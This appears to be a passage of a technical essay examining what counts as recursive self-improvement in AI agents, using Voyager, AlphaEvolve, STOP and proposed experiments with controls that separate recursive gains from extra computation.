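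Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* that an agent must assess and adapt its own learning to keep improving across many kinds of task. In their account, the agent must know its own abilities and the available ways to learn, plan what and how to learn, and evaluate whether the plan is working. For most current agents, engineers have done much of this work in advance by choosing the tasks, training method and measure of success.

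Liu and van der Schaar give two reasons why an outside loop may stop working. The agent may face tasks the loop wasn't designed for, or it may outgrow the loop, for instance when it gets better at producing solutions than at judging them. Their division also allows for mixed cases. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, chooses its own tasks but learns each new skill by a fixed method. Based on three case studies, Liu and van der Schaar suggest that agents with more control over their learning make more sustained progress, but they say only systematic studies could confirm this.

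An agent can control its own learning without improving itself recursively. For example, it could decide every week whether to write notes or train its weights, but always use the same method to decide.

### The objection that something always stays fixed

Every program needs something fixed to run on. The revisable editor depends on a frozen model, a Python interpreter and a processor. Even a Gödel machine cannot rewrite the clock or other storage reserved for the hardware. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. No system has ever met the strict definition if it forbids every fixed part. But once some fixed parts are allowed, it is unclear why a fixed instruction for writing notes should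 count against an agent.

A result by Kirsch and Schmidhuber makes the objection stronger. They show that for any network that rewrites all its own weights, there is a network with fixed weights and a large enough memory that gives the same outputs for every sequence of inputs. The construction is simple:

1. Copy the self-modifying network's starting weights into the other network's memory.
2. Set the other network's fixed weights so that it works as an emulator, a program that imitates another machine.
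3. At each step, the emulator reads the stored weights, calculates the output and the new weights that the self-modifying network would have produced, and puts the new weights back in memory.

Conversely, a network with fixed weights is equivalent to a self-modifying network that replaces some of its weights with the same values at every step. A self-modifying network also has a fixed part, its architecture. A square layer with 100 activations (the numbers that pass through it) has 10,000 weights, so the network has to reuse the same activations many times to calculate a new value for every weight. The architecture determines how it reuses them.

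*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* similarly concludes, for programs in general, that a single fixed program can simulate a system whose mechanisms all change, if those mechanisms are computable with the same resources. The paper adds that this does not determine how fast the system's practical abilities can grow.

Whether a system changes its weights or its memory is therefore partly a matter of description. This is a good reason not to base the test on weights, but we can still distinguish a system that rewrites itself from one improved by an outside loop. The emulator keeps its learning procedure in memory and behaves identically to the self-modifying network. If the network finds better ways to learn, so does the emulator, and the fourth question has the same answer for both.

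Luo and colleagues best answer the rest of the objection. They argue that the important question is which component changes with the history of revisions, not whether some outer recipe stays fixed. If an editor's instructions change, a Python interpreter carries out the new ones, but it doesn't affect whether the editor adds a narrow check or a general one. The fixed instruction for writing notes, by contrast, determines how the agent responds to every failure.

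An experimenter can test for this causal difference, whatever the parts are called, by undoing the revision from round one and running round two again. Without its new instructions, the revisable editor would handle the missing cent differently, while the note-taking agent would write the same kind of note with or without its earlier note about leap years.

An improver can count as recursive even if its training procedure is fixed, as long as it learns from the results of its own earlier revisions and gets better at making new ones. Code that changes in every round does not make an improver recursive if a human designer writes the changes, or if they come from a search that learns nothing from earlier rounds.

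Under this reply, the distinction is still partly one of degree. The frozen model inside the revisable editor is less neutral than an interpreter, because it can follow new instructions only if it understands them, and its training influences every edit it makes. The answer to the fourth question would also be yes, but trivially, for an editor that can change only how many failures it reads before each edit. Schmidhuber's requirement of a universal language excludes that case. A claim of recursive self-improvement is therefore not very informative unless it specifies what stays fixed as well as what changes.

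People wrote the first version of every system that rewrites itself. Liu and van der Schaar argue that this doesn't make all of its learning external, because an agent's origin matters less than who makes the decisions while it learns. Origin does matter for Kirsch and Schmidhuber's equivalence, because something has to set the emulator's fixed weights. They mention that random fixed weights might leave a network enough freedom to modify itself, but they did not test this.

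The answer can also depend on what counts as part of the system. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an entire AI research and development operation, which may include human researchers. If engineers study the fixed editor's mistakes and rewrite the editor every month, earlier changes do alter how this wider system makes later ones, but the system that improves itself is the company, not the coding agent. Luo and colleagues likewise do not count a designer's growing expertise as recursion in the system that the designer improves. Either way of defining the system is legitimate, as long as all four questions use the same definition.

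### What would demonstrate recursion

Luo and colleagues propose an experiment that would provide the missing evidence. They distinguish three roles. A *learner* performs the task. A *learning procedure* determines what experience to collect, how to judge it and how to turn it into updates. The *improver*, a term they use more narrowly than usual, revises that procedure.

In their example, a robot arm keeps missing a grasp, and the program that rewards its attempts counts a slipping object as a success. An editor corrects the reward program and records why the correction worked. These records are the editor's *repair knowledge*. The arm's controller is the learner, the reward program is part of the learning procedure, and the editor is the improver. If a robot trained with the corrected program grasps better, the learning procedure has improved, but that alone is not evidence of recursion.

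Recursion requires two further links. In the first, called R1, knowledge from earlier repairs makes the improver better at revising learning procedures for new failures. In the second, R2, the improved improver helps produce its own next improvement. Let I₀ be the improver before it learned from earlier repairs and I₁ the improver afterwards. I₁ then revises itself twice from the same new records. I₂ is the result when it can use its repair knowledge, and I₂* is the result when the experimenters withhold that knowledge. The two links are

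R1: J(I₁(F)) > J(I₀(F))

R2: J(I₂(F)) > J(I₁(F)) and J(I₂(F)) > J(I₂*(F))

Here F is a set of new failures, I(F) is the learning procedure that an improver produces from them, and J is the success rate of a learner trained with that procedure. All learners start from the same state with the same training budget.

The experiment has two rounds. In the first, I₀ and I₁ receive the same failures, tools, objectives and revision budget, and each produces a learning procedure. The experimenters train identical learners with these procedures and compare the results. In the second round, I₁ makes its two self-revisions, and the experimenters test I₂ and I₂* in the same way. Suppose the robots then perform as follows:

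| Improver behind the robot's training | Successful grasps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| I₀, before the earlier repairs | 60 |
| I₁, after the earlier repairs | 66 |
| I₂*, self-revision without the repair knowledge | 70 |
| I₂, self-revision with the repair knowledge | 71 |

The rise from 60 to 66 supports R1. The rise from 66 to 71 gives little support for R2, because I₁ would have reached 70 without anything it had learned from the earlier repairs. The difference between I₂ and I₂* is only one grasp in a hundred, which could easily be chance. If I₂* had scored 73, the experiment would have failed to show R2, even though the scores rose steadily from 60 to 66 to 71. If I₂* had scored 66, the repair knowledge would account for the whole gain from 66 to 71.

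Withholding the repair knowledge is called a *frozen-knowledge control*. This is easy if the knowledge is in a memory file, because the experimenters can restore an earlier copy. It is harder if the knowledge is in the improver's weights, because restoring earlier weights would also replace I₁ with an older improver, and the two self-revisions would no longer have the same starting point. Luo and colleagues leave the design of that control open.

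The new failures must also be of kinds the improver has never learned from, or the experiment may only measure memory. The improver must not be able to change any part of the final check on the robots. The base model, tools and budget must stay the same, so that extra practice or computing time cannot explain the gain.

A simpler *fixed-improver control* keeps the original improver in place while the rest of the system continues to improve. If the full system does better, revising the improver has helped, but the comparison cannot show which knowledge was responsible. Researchers have run this control on some coding agents and simulated systems, because software tests make each trial easy to run. Luo and colleagues found no robot study that isolated either link.

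The proposed experiment would take an estimated 1,200 practice attempts on real robots per run. That allows 300 attempts, the number used per condition in an earlier robot study called FIERCE, for each of four trained learners, one per improver in the table. The estimate assumes that simulation has already narrowed each improver's proposals to one, and it excludes the final tests and the work of resetting the robots.

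*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a different standard, *positive recursive gain*. A system must help produce its successor, and the successor must then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. If an improver needed 1,000 trials to raise a robot's success rate from 60 to 65 percent, its successor would have to achieve a comparable further gain in fewer trials, or a larger one in the same number. The two-link experiment does not require improvement to become more efficient, so an improver could satisfy R2 with every self-revision even as its gains shrank from six additional successful grasps per hundred to three, then one.

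## What changes and what stays fixed in Voyager and AlphaEvolve?

Voyager and AlphaEvolve both get better results over time while the language models inside them stay frozen. Voyager, from 2023, plays the video game Minecraft and saves the programs that work. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. Some of its results have reduced the computing time needed to train Google's own models, so AlphaEvolve, unlike Voyager, can indirectly affect the model it runs on.

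### How Voyager learns a skill

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to Minecraft, a game where players gather materials and turn them into better and better tools. GPT-4 received a text description of the agent's surroundings and possessions instead of seeing the screen, and it acted by writing short JavaScript programs. The researchers had no access to GPT-4's weights, so anything Voyager learned had to be stored outside the model.

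In Voyager's *automatic curriculum*, GPT-4 reads the agent's current state and its lists of completed and failed tasks, then proposes a task that should be novel but not too hard. The researchers ruled out building and planting tasks because checking them would require vision. A *skill library* stores each working program with a short description. For a new task, Voyager retrieves the five programs that seem most relevant and includes them in GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 writes a program, the game runs it, and any errors or other feedback go into the prompt for the next attempt. After four failed attempts, Voyager moves on to another task.

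Voyager's algorithm and the examples in its prompts show how it would learn to make a wooden pickaxe:

1. The curriculum proposes the task, and GPT-4 writes a program for it.
2. The program runs, but the agent ends up with a crafting table, six planks, four sticks and no pickaxe.
3. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, compares these items with the task. It reports a failure and advises using the table, three planks and two sticks.
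4. GPT-4 reads its old program together with this advice and writes a new version.
5. Once the critic finds a pickaxe among the agent's possessions, Voyager saves the program as `craftWoodenPickaxe`. The cheaper model GPT-3.5 writes the description.
6. A later task requires cobblestone, which the agent can mine only with a pickaxe. GPT-4 writes `mineCobblestone`, which runs `craftWoodenPickaxe` if the agent has no pickaxe, then finds stone and mines eight blocks.

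In Voyager, the critic is the evaluator, and the acceptance rule is to save any program that passes once. The critic sometimes made mistakes, such as failing to recognise that a piece of spider string meant the agent had killed a spider. The published algorithm only adds skills and, unlike the success-story algorithm, never checks whether an earlier change is still worth keeping.

### What the library added

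In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager discovered 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other agents Wang and colleagues tested. It reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent. Only Voyager reached diamond tools, and it did so in just one of three runs. The comparison favoured Voyager, because the other agents were designed for text tasks and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft.

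Without the library, Voyager took about as long to make wooden and stone tools as it did with it, and somewhat longer to make iron ones. But it never made diamond tools, and its discoveries levelled off. The researchers then put the agents in a new world with empty inventories and gave them four unfamiliar tasks. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds in successful attempts, with the number of successes out of three in brackets.

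| Task | Voyager | Voyager without its library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3) | 36 (2) | 39 (1) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3) | 30 (3) | 30 (1) |
| Lava bucket | 21 (3) | 27 (3) | none (0) |
| Compass | 18 (3) | 26 (3) | 30 (2) |

AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts without the library and succeeded in 4 with it, so the saved programs were useful even to an agent that had not written them.

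Other components mattered more for exploration. Replacing the curriculum with a random one reduced the number of items Voyager found by 93 percent, and removing the critic reduced it by 73 percent. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. This difference is larger than the one between Voyager and its competitors, so much of Voyager's ability came from a model it could not change.

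Under the four-question test, Voyager is an agent in an external learning loop. It can change its library and record of tasks. GPT-4 proposes each skill, and another instance of GPT-4 judges it. Old skills make new ones easier to learn because GPT-4 can reuse their code, as the golden sword shows, but they contain knowledge about Minecraft, not about how to write or select skills. After a hundred skills, Voyager still follows the same instructions, retrieves five programs and stops after four attempts. An old program might influence GPT-4's coding style, which would be a very weak form of recursion, but the experiments did not test for this.

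### What later work on skills and memory found

Skill libraries have since become common, though a skill is now often a package of written instructions and code. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested human-curated skills on 87 tasks, using 18 combinations of model and scaffold. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Short, focused skills worked better than exhaustive ones.

Skills that models write for themselves have had mixed results. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, agents on one benchmark scored 1.3 percentage points lower on average with self-written skills than with none. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found that self-written skills helped, but less than human-written ones. In *SkillAxe* (2026), an Excel assistant's success rate rose from 16 to 52 percent with 69 skills that a model had written from similar training tasks. That similarity may explain the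 large gain. A second skill library did equally well with 22 skills, because its method could improve an existing skill instead of always adding another.

Skills seem to help mainly by making a model more reliable. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, found that a skill gave the agent a stable procedure to follow in 65.7 percent of the cases they classified, and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5 percent. If this holds more widely, a growing library mostly helps a frozen model make better use of what it already knows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that the benefits shrink when agents have to find the right skill in a large collection. Even so, retrieving and refining skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general benchmark for agents, from 57.7 to 65.5 percent.

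An agent's score can rise without the agent learning from its failures. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, five of the seven robot skills that passed the final exam were first drafts. Revising an earlier version beat starting again in all eight controlled comparisons, but most of the advantage came from having the earlier version rather than from feedback on its performance. The paper describes its recursion as "over the artifact, not over the author", meaning that the skills are revised but the model that writes them is not. The same is true of Voyager.

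Some newer systems can change more than their skills. In *SkillRL*, the skill library grows while reinforcement learning trains the agent's policy. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Recuris, which can also revise how an agent tracks its progress, when it retrieves a skill and how it checks that a step is complete. On a set of customer-service tasks, Recuris raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 72.4 to 87.9 percent.

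Recuris uses a separate "Meta-Agent" to diagnose failures and write the revisions. With Recuris's detailed records of each run, the Meta-Agent identified the faulty part of the memory 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 13.0 percent when it was given only whether the task had succeeded. A revision takes effect only if it fixes the original failures without making the agent worse on other tasks. Yu and colleagues call this loop "bounded". The Meta-Agent and the acceptance rule never change, so Recuris changes how an agent uses its memory but not how later revisions are made.

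MetaSkill-Evolve, another system from 2026, does change how it makes later revisions. Its task skills tell an agent how to do its work, and its meta-skill guides the five agents that improve the task skills. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* describes a fast loop that revises the task skills and a slow one that revises the meta-skill. The same five agents run both loops, so they can rewrite their own instructions and follow the new version in later rounds. The answer to the fourth question is therefore yes, even though all five agents use the same frozen model.

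MetaSkill-Evolve raised accuracy over that model alone by 23.5 percentage points on the OfficeQA benchmark, 16.1 on SealQA and 1.9 on ALFWorld. These gains include everything the task skills contributed. MetaSkill-Evolve also beat methods that improve only the task skills, which is better evidence that revising the meta-skill helped. Showing that the meta-skill had become better at improving itself would require the second link in Luo and colleagues' proposed experiment.

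### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

AlphaEvolve works on whatever program a user gives it. Its predecessor, FunSearch, presented by Google DeepMind in 2023, could evolve a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of samples from small language models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the new system could evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language with only thousands of samples. It also worked better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

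The user describes the problem, provides an initial program, marks the parts AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each version. Google Cloud's developer guide, *Use AlphaEvolve*, suggests starting with a small problem, such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns.

Suppose the evaluator uses two maps. One has four towns at the corners of a square with sides of 10 km. The other has four towns along a straight road, at kilometres 0, 1, −2 and 5. The initial program visits the towns in the order listed, which on the square means crossing both diagonals. Its trips are 48.3 km and 16 km long. AlphaEvolve tries to maximise the score, so the evaluator uses the negative of the total distance, −64.3. One round works as follows:

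1. The controller, the program that runs the loop, picks a parent program from the database, along with other programs for inspiration. At first, the database contains only the initial program.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's description.
3. A Gemini model replies with an edit, which specifies the lines to replace and the new lines. Here it replaces the listed order with the rule "go to the nearest town not yet visited".
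4. The controller applies the edit, and the evaluator runs the new program. The trip around the square is now 40 km long, while the one along the road is still 16 km, so the score is −56.
5. The controller adds the new program to the database, where it can become the parent of later versions.

In the next round, the prompt can include both programs and their scores. Gemini might add a step that swaps two stops whenever this shortens the trip. The trip along the road then falls to 14 km, and the score rises to −54, the best possible for these maps. The second edit builds on the first, but AlphaEvolve searches for it in the same way. Google Cloud tells customers that this cycle "repeats recursively", a much looser use of the word than Schmidhuber's.

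On real problems, thousands of programs may compete. The 2025 version used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate fewer, better ones. Quick tests eliminated weak programs early, because a full evaluation could take about 100 hours of computing. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applied the method to computing on encrypted data, explains that only correct programs with high scores return to the database. The selection method also keeps some variety among the programs, so the search does not settle on one approach too early.

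People still have to decide what counts as a good program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months refining their problems. They often discovered missing constraints only after seeing the results.

### One part of the search can change

AlphaEvolve has an optional feature called *meta-prompt evolution*. A language model suggests instructions and background information for the prompts, and the system evolves these suggestions in a separate database. The prompts that guide edits can therefore improve during a search.

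Novikov and colleagues turned this feature off in one matrix multiplication experiment and got worse results. This resembles a fixed-improver control and suggests that better instructions led to better edits. The answer to the fourth question is therefore a limited yes when the feature is on. AlphaEvolve can change only the text of the prompts this way, while the models, the controller, the selection method and the user's evaluator stay fixed.

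AlphaEvolve can also evolve search programs. For many mathematical problems, each new program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution found by earlier programs. Early programs made large improvements to crude solutions, and later programs specialised in refining good ones. The programs became better at solving the user's problem, but they did not replace the search method that AlphaEvolve used to produce them.

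### Results in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications of individual numbers. Matrices are tables of numbers, and neural networks multiply them constantly. The best general method since 1969 had needed 49 multiplications. Both methods also work on larger matrices if a program divides the matrices into blocks and applies the method repeatedly. With the new method, multiplying two n × n matrices this way takes about n^2.79 operations. Methods with lower exponents already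 existed, but they are faster in practice only for extremely large matrices.

Other groups have built similar systems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a longer study of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, lists several open-source versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

### Results that Google used to build AI

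Google also applied AlphaEvolve to its own data centres, where a scheduler assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory cannot accept another job, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 8 processors and 10 GB free, so c is 0.25, m is 0.8 and the score is about −4.6. A scores higher, and would have 2 processors and 8 GB left after taking the job. B would have 6 processors left but only 2 GB of memory, too little for many jobs.

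Google tested the formula in a simulator and then used it in all its data centres. Novikov and colleagues reported that it recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

AlphaEvolve also sped up a *kernel* (a small program that runs on an AI chip) that Google uses to multiply matrices when it trains Gemini. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tile size, which made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. Separately, it made FlashAttention, another common kernel, 32 percent faster for a model already in use.

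AlphaEvolve's first contribution to chip design was smaller. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's TPUs, the company's AI chips. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming chip. Other design software had independently found the same improvement.

A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's report on its use, *AlphaEvolve* (2026). One of its circuit designs, which Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean called counterintuitive but efficient, was built directly into the chip. In two days, it also found better rules for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

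### What does a 1 percent saving do to the next round?

In its original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind highlighted that the system had made training its own underlying models more efficient. Novikov and colleagues were more cautious, calling the gains "moderate" and writing that improving the next version of AlphaEvolve in this way takes months.

Most of that path lies outside AlphaEvolve. Engineers choose a kernel and write an evaluator, and AlphaEvolve finds a faster version. Google then has to adopt it, train a new Gemini model and connect that model to AlphaEvolve. People can stop or redirect the process at every stage except the search itself.

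Suppose Gemini takes 100 days to train, and the faster kernel cuts that to 99. The new rule changes how the chip divides up the calculation, not what it calculates, so the resulting model should be no more capable. The next version of AlphaEvolve would get the same model one day earlier but would be no better at proposing edits.

Google could instead use the extra day to train the model further, which would give it about 1.01 percent more training in the same 100 days (1/0.99 ≈ 1.0101). If doubling the amount of training reduced a model's error rate by 5 percent, an extra 1.01 percent would reduce it by about 0.07 percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.985 percent. Any effect on AlphaEvolve's next edits would be very hard to detect.

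The feedback can also be estimated another way. Assume that the saving a search finds is proportional to the computing power available to it. If the first search saves 1 percent, the next has about 1.01 percent more computing power and saves 1.01 percent instead of 1 percent. Each percentage point saved therefore leads to about 0.01 points of further savings. If r is this feedback factor, an initial saving of s eventually grows to approximately

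s + rs + r²s + … = s/(1 − r)

With s = 1 percent and r = 0.01, the total is about 1.01 percent. For the feedback to sustain itself, r would have to be at least 1, roughly a hundred times larger. The assumption is generous, because engineers usually find the easiest savings first.

Savings can still add up without this kind of feedback. If every round cut training time by another 1 percent, training time would halve after 69 rounds, or about 35 years at two rounds a year. One kernel could not provide all these savings, however. If making it 23 percent faster cut training time by 1 percent, it must have taken up only about 5 percent of that time to begin with, and speeding it up further could never save more than that 5 percent.

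The 1 percent figure comes from software that Google's engineers had already optimised heavily. Klarna's result shows that the gain can be much larger elsewhere, but AlphaEvolve does not run on Klarna's model. Even if all the computing power recovered by the data-centre formula went to training Gemini, the two savings together would allow only about 1.7 percent more training.

AlphaEvolve may help more by saving engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues wrote that it cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from several months to days, although Google DeepMind's announcement gave the original time as weeks. Faster engineering lets a company try more ideas before it trains its next model, and the calculations above do not include this benefit.

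A more direct path would be to train the next Gemini model on what AlphaEvolve has found, which Novikov and colleagues suggested as a natural next step. This could make the model itself better at proposing edits. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such delayed gains from improvements to a system that is already running. AlphaEvolve can use a better program in its next round, but it would benefit from a better Gemini model only after Google trained it and added it to the system.

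## Does STOP, a program that improves its own code, meet the definition?

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which searches for better versions of a user's program, STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer) also searches for better versions of itself. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short Python program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then gave the program its own source code to improve. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* credits STOP and the later Darwin Gödel Machine with bringing the term "recursive self-improvement" to systems with a frozen language model and an editable scaffold. But Zelikman and colleagues wrote that STOP is "not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model never changes.

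### How the recursion works

An improver I takes three inputs: a utility function u that scores solutions, a starting solution s, and a language model L. It returns a new solution, ideally one with a higher score:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

In the experiments, every solution was a program. The researchers wrote the first improver, I₀, called the *seed improver*. It gives the model the current program and a description of the utility function, prompts it for a batch of better versions, scores each one and returns the best.

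Because an improver is a program too, it can also be the starting solution. STOP then needs a way to score improvers, and it uses the average score of the programs they produce on a set of tasks, D:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

This is the *meta-utility*. If an improver receives two weak programs and returns versions that score 0.6 and 0.8, its meta-utility is 0.7. In each round, the current improver works on its own source code, with û as the utility function:

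Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The researchers choose in advance how many rounds the loop runs. While revising an improver, the model can read that the score is an average over some tasks, but not what the tasks are, so it cannot tailor the improver to any one of them.

Here is how two rounds might go. The scores are invented, but GPT-4 proposed all of these strategies in the experiments.

1. I₀ sends GPT-4 its own source code and gets back three new versions. One changes random characters in a program and keeps the best result. Another asks GPT-4 for suggestions at three *temperatures*, settings that make its answers more or less varied. The third only rewords the prompt.
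2. I₀ calculates the meta-utility of each version by running it on five tasks. With the three-temperature version, the resulting programs score 0.60, 0.66, 0.64, 0.70 and 0.65, an average of 0.65. The other two versions average 0.50 and 0.61.
3. I₀ returns the three-temperature version, which becomes I₁.
4. I₁ now receives its own source code and asks for new versions at three temperatures. One of the answers at the highest temperature keeps the three best programs found so far and asks GPT-4 to improve each of them again.
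5. This version has a meta-utility of 0.70, the highest of the batch, so it becomes I₂.

In the second round, I₀ would have queried the language model at only one temperature and might not have produced this version. The first change therefore affected how STOP made the second.

The nesting requires many model calls. One configuration in the paper allowed 25 meta-utility calculations, each covering five tasks with up to 25 model responses per task, for a maximum of 3,125 responses. In practice, a round of the main experiment took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

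### Learning parity with noise

For the main experiment, Zelikman and colleagues chose a puzzle called *learning parity with noise*. A hidden rule picks some positions in a string of bits, and the label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. If the rule picks the first, third and fifth bits, the label of 10110 is 0, because those bits are 1, 1 and 0. A program receives 100 labelled strings, a few of them mislabelled, and has to predict the labels of 20 new ones.

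This problem appears to be very hard when the strings are long. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, describe its hardness as a foundational assumption in cryptography, and according to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), the best algorithms still need only slightly less than exponential time. But the STOP experiment used strings of just 10 bits, so a program could check all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules. If 5 percent of the training labels are wrong, the true rule disagrees with about 5 of the 100 labels, while a wrong rule usually disagrees with about 50. The experiment therefore tested whether an improver could get GPT-4 to write a suitable program that ran within a short time limit, not whether it could solve a hard problem in cryptography.

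The seed improver's programs got about 61 percent of the labels right, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4's score on new puzzles, averaged over five runs, rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement, but individual runs did not always improve from one round to the next.

The researchers also tested two simpler methods. A chain-of-thought baseline, which made one attempt and never used the utility function, scored 57.7 percent when its program ran without errors. A greedy baseline scored 64.2 percent by taking the best program from each batch and asking for improvements to it until the budget ran out. The greedy method is the tougher comparison because it uses the whole budget but never changes how it searches. It beat the seed improver by about three points, so extra calls to GPT-4 can produce a gain of that size without self-improvement.

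### What the transfer test shows

Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five new tasks without changing it further. The scores in the table are averages.

| Task | Starting program | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance, a programming-contest puzzle | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment, placing facilities at locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
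| 3-SAT, finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut, dividing a network into two groups | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved improver did better on all five tasks, although it barely helped with quadratic assignment. The improver contains no method for solving 3-SAT. GPT-4 wrote the solvers, and the improver's code determined how to prompt it and which solver to keep. The rise on 3-SAT from 21.2 to 75.1 percent therefore shows that STOP had produced a way of using GPT-4 that also works outside the task used to improve it.

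This test matters more than the paper's theoretical guarantee, which covers new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average score of every improver up to l characters long on n training tasks is within ε of its true average, where

ε = √((l ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

and |Σ| is the number of different characters. For improvers of up to 2,000 characters, with 100 possible characters, guaranteeing an error below 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence would take more than 900,000 tasks. STOP trained on five copies of one task.

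But the transfer test does not show how much of the gain came from better search rather than more search. The improver it used, whose code the paper prints, requests a batch of programs at each of three temperatures, while the seed requests only one batch, so the improver can search through up to three times as many candidates. It also recalculates the temperatures from the scores but never uses the new values. A comparison with the greedy baseline on the five new tasks would have helped, but the paper reports none.

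Later studies of scaffolds have found that this distinction can matter a great deal. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave several methods the same budget on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark. Without access to the tests, agents with automatically revised scaffolds solved 67.4 percent of tasks on average, while agents that made several attempts with the original scaffold and picked one solved 72.3 percent. In the long games of ARC-AGI-3, however, revising the scaffold beat repeatedly revising the agent's attempts by 80 percent. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) likewise found that overfitting or extra computation explained a large share of the gains in many settings. STOP's transfer results make overfitting to the parity task an unlikely explanation for its gains, but extra computation could still explain them.

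### A better improver may be worse at improving itself

STOP selects improvers by the quality of the parity programs they produce, then uses those improvers to improve an improver. Zelikman and colleagues expected improvers that were better at the first job to be better at the second, but noted that an improver can get better at improving other programs without getting better at improving itself.

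GPT-3.5, for example, sometimes proposed improvers that randomly replaced text in a program, with a low probability for each line. If the probability is 2 percent, a 5-line solution has a 90 percent chance of staying unchanged (0.98⁵), but a 50-line improver has only a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰). The method could therefore do little harm to short parity programs but still damage the improver badly.

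Scoring an improver directly on how well it improves improvers seems circular, since the resulting improver needs a score too. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues found a way around this. They consider a *maximiser* M, a program that takes a utility function and returns a solution without needing a starting one. Let ũ(M) be its average score on ordinary tasks. They then define

u^λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ, and u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ

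Each evaluation flips a weighted coin that lands heads with probability λ. If it lands heads, the evaluation tests M on a task. If it lands tails, the evaluation uses M to search for a better maximiser, then flips again for that one. With λ = 1/4, a quarter of the evaluations test M itself, about 19 percent test the maximiser that M produces, and about 14 percent test the next one. On average, an evaluation uses a maximiser four times. This rewards a program for the successors it leads to, as the Gödel machine's utility function does, but by sampling instead of proof. The experiments used the simpler meta-utility.

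The STOP experiments also lacked a fixed-improver control. *Who Improves the Robot?* notes that STOP's improvers were judged by the programs they generated, whereas those of two later systems, Hyperagents and SelfSearch, were compared with a fixed improver. Researchers could give STOP's I₀ and I₃ the same improver to revise, with the same budget, and compare the results. In Duan and colleagues' terms, STOP is structurally recursive, because each new improver carries out the next revision, but nobody has shown that it is effectively recursive.

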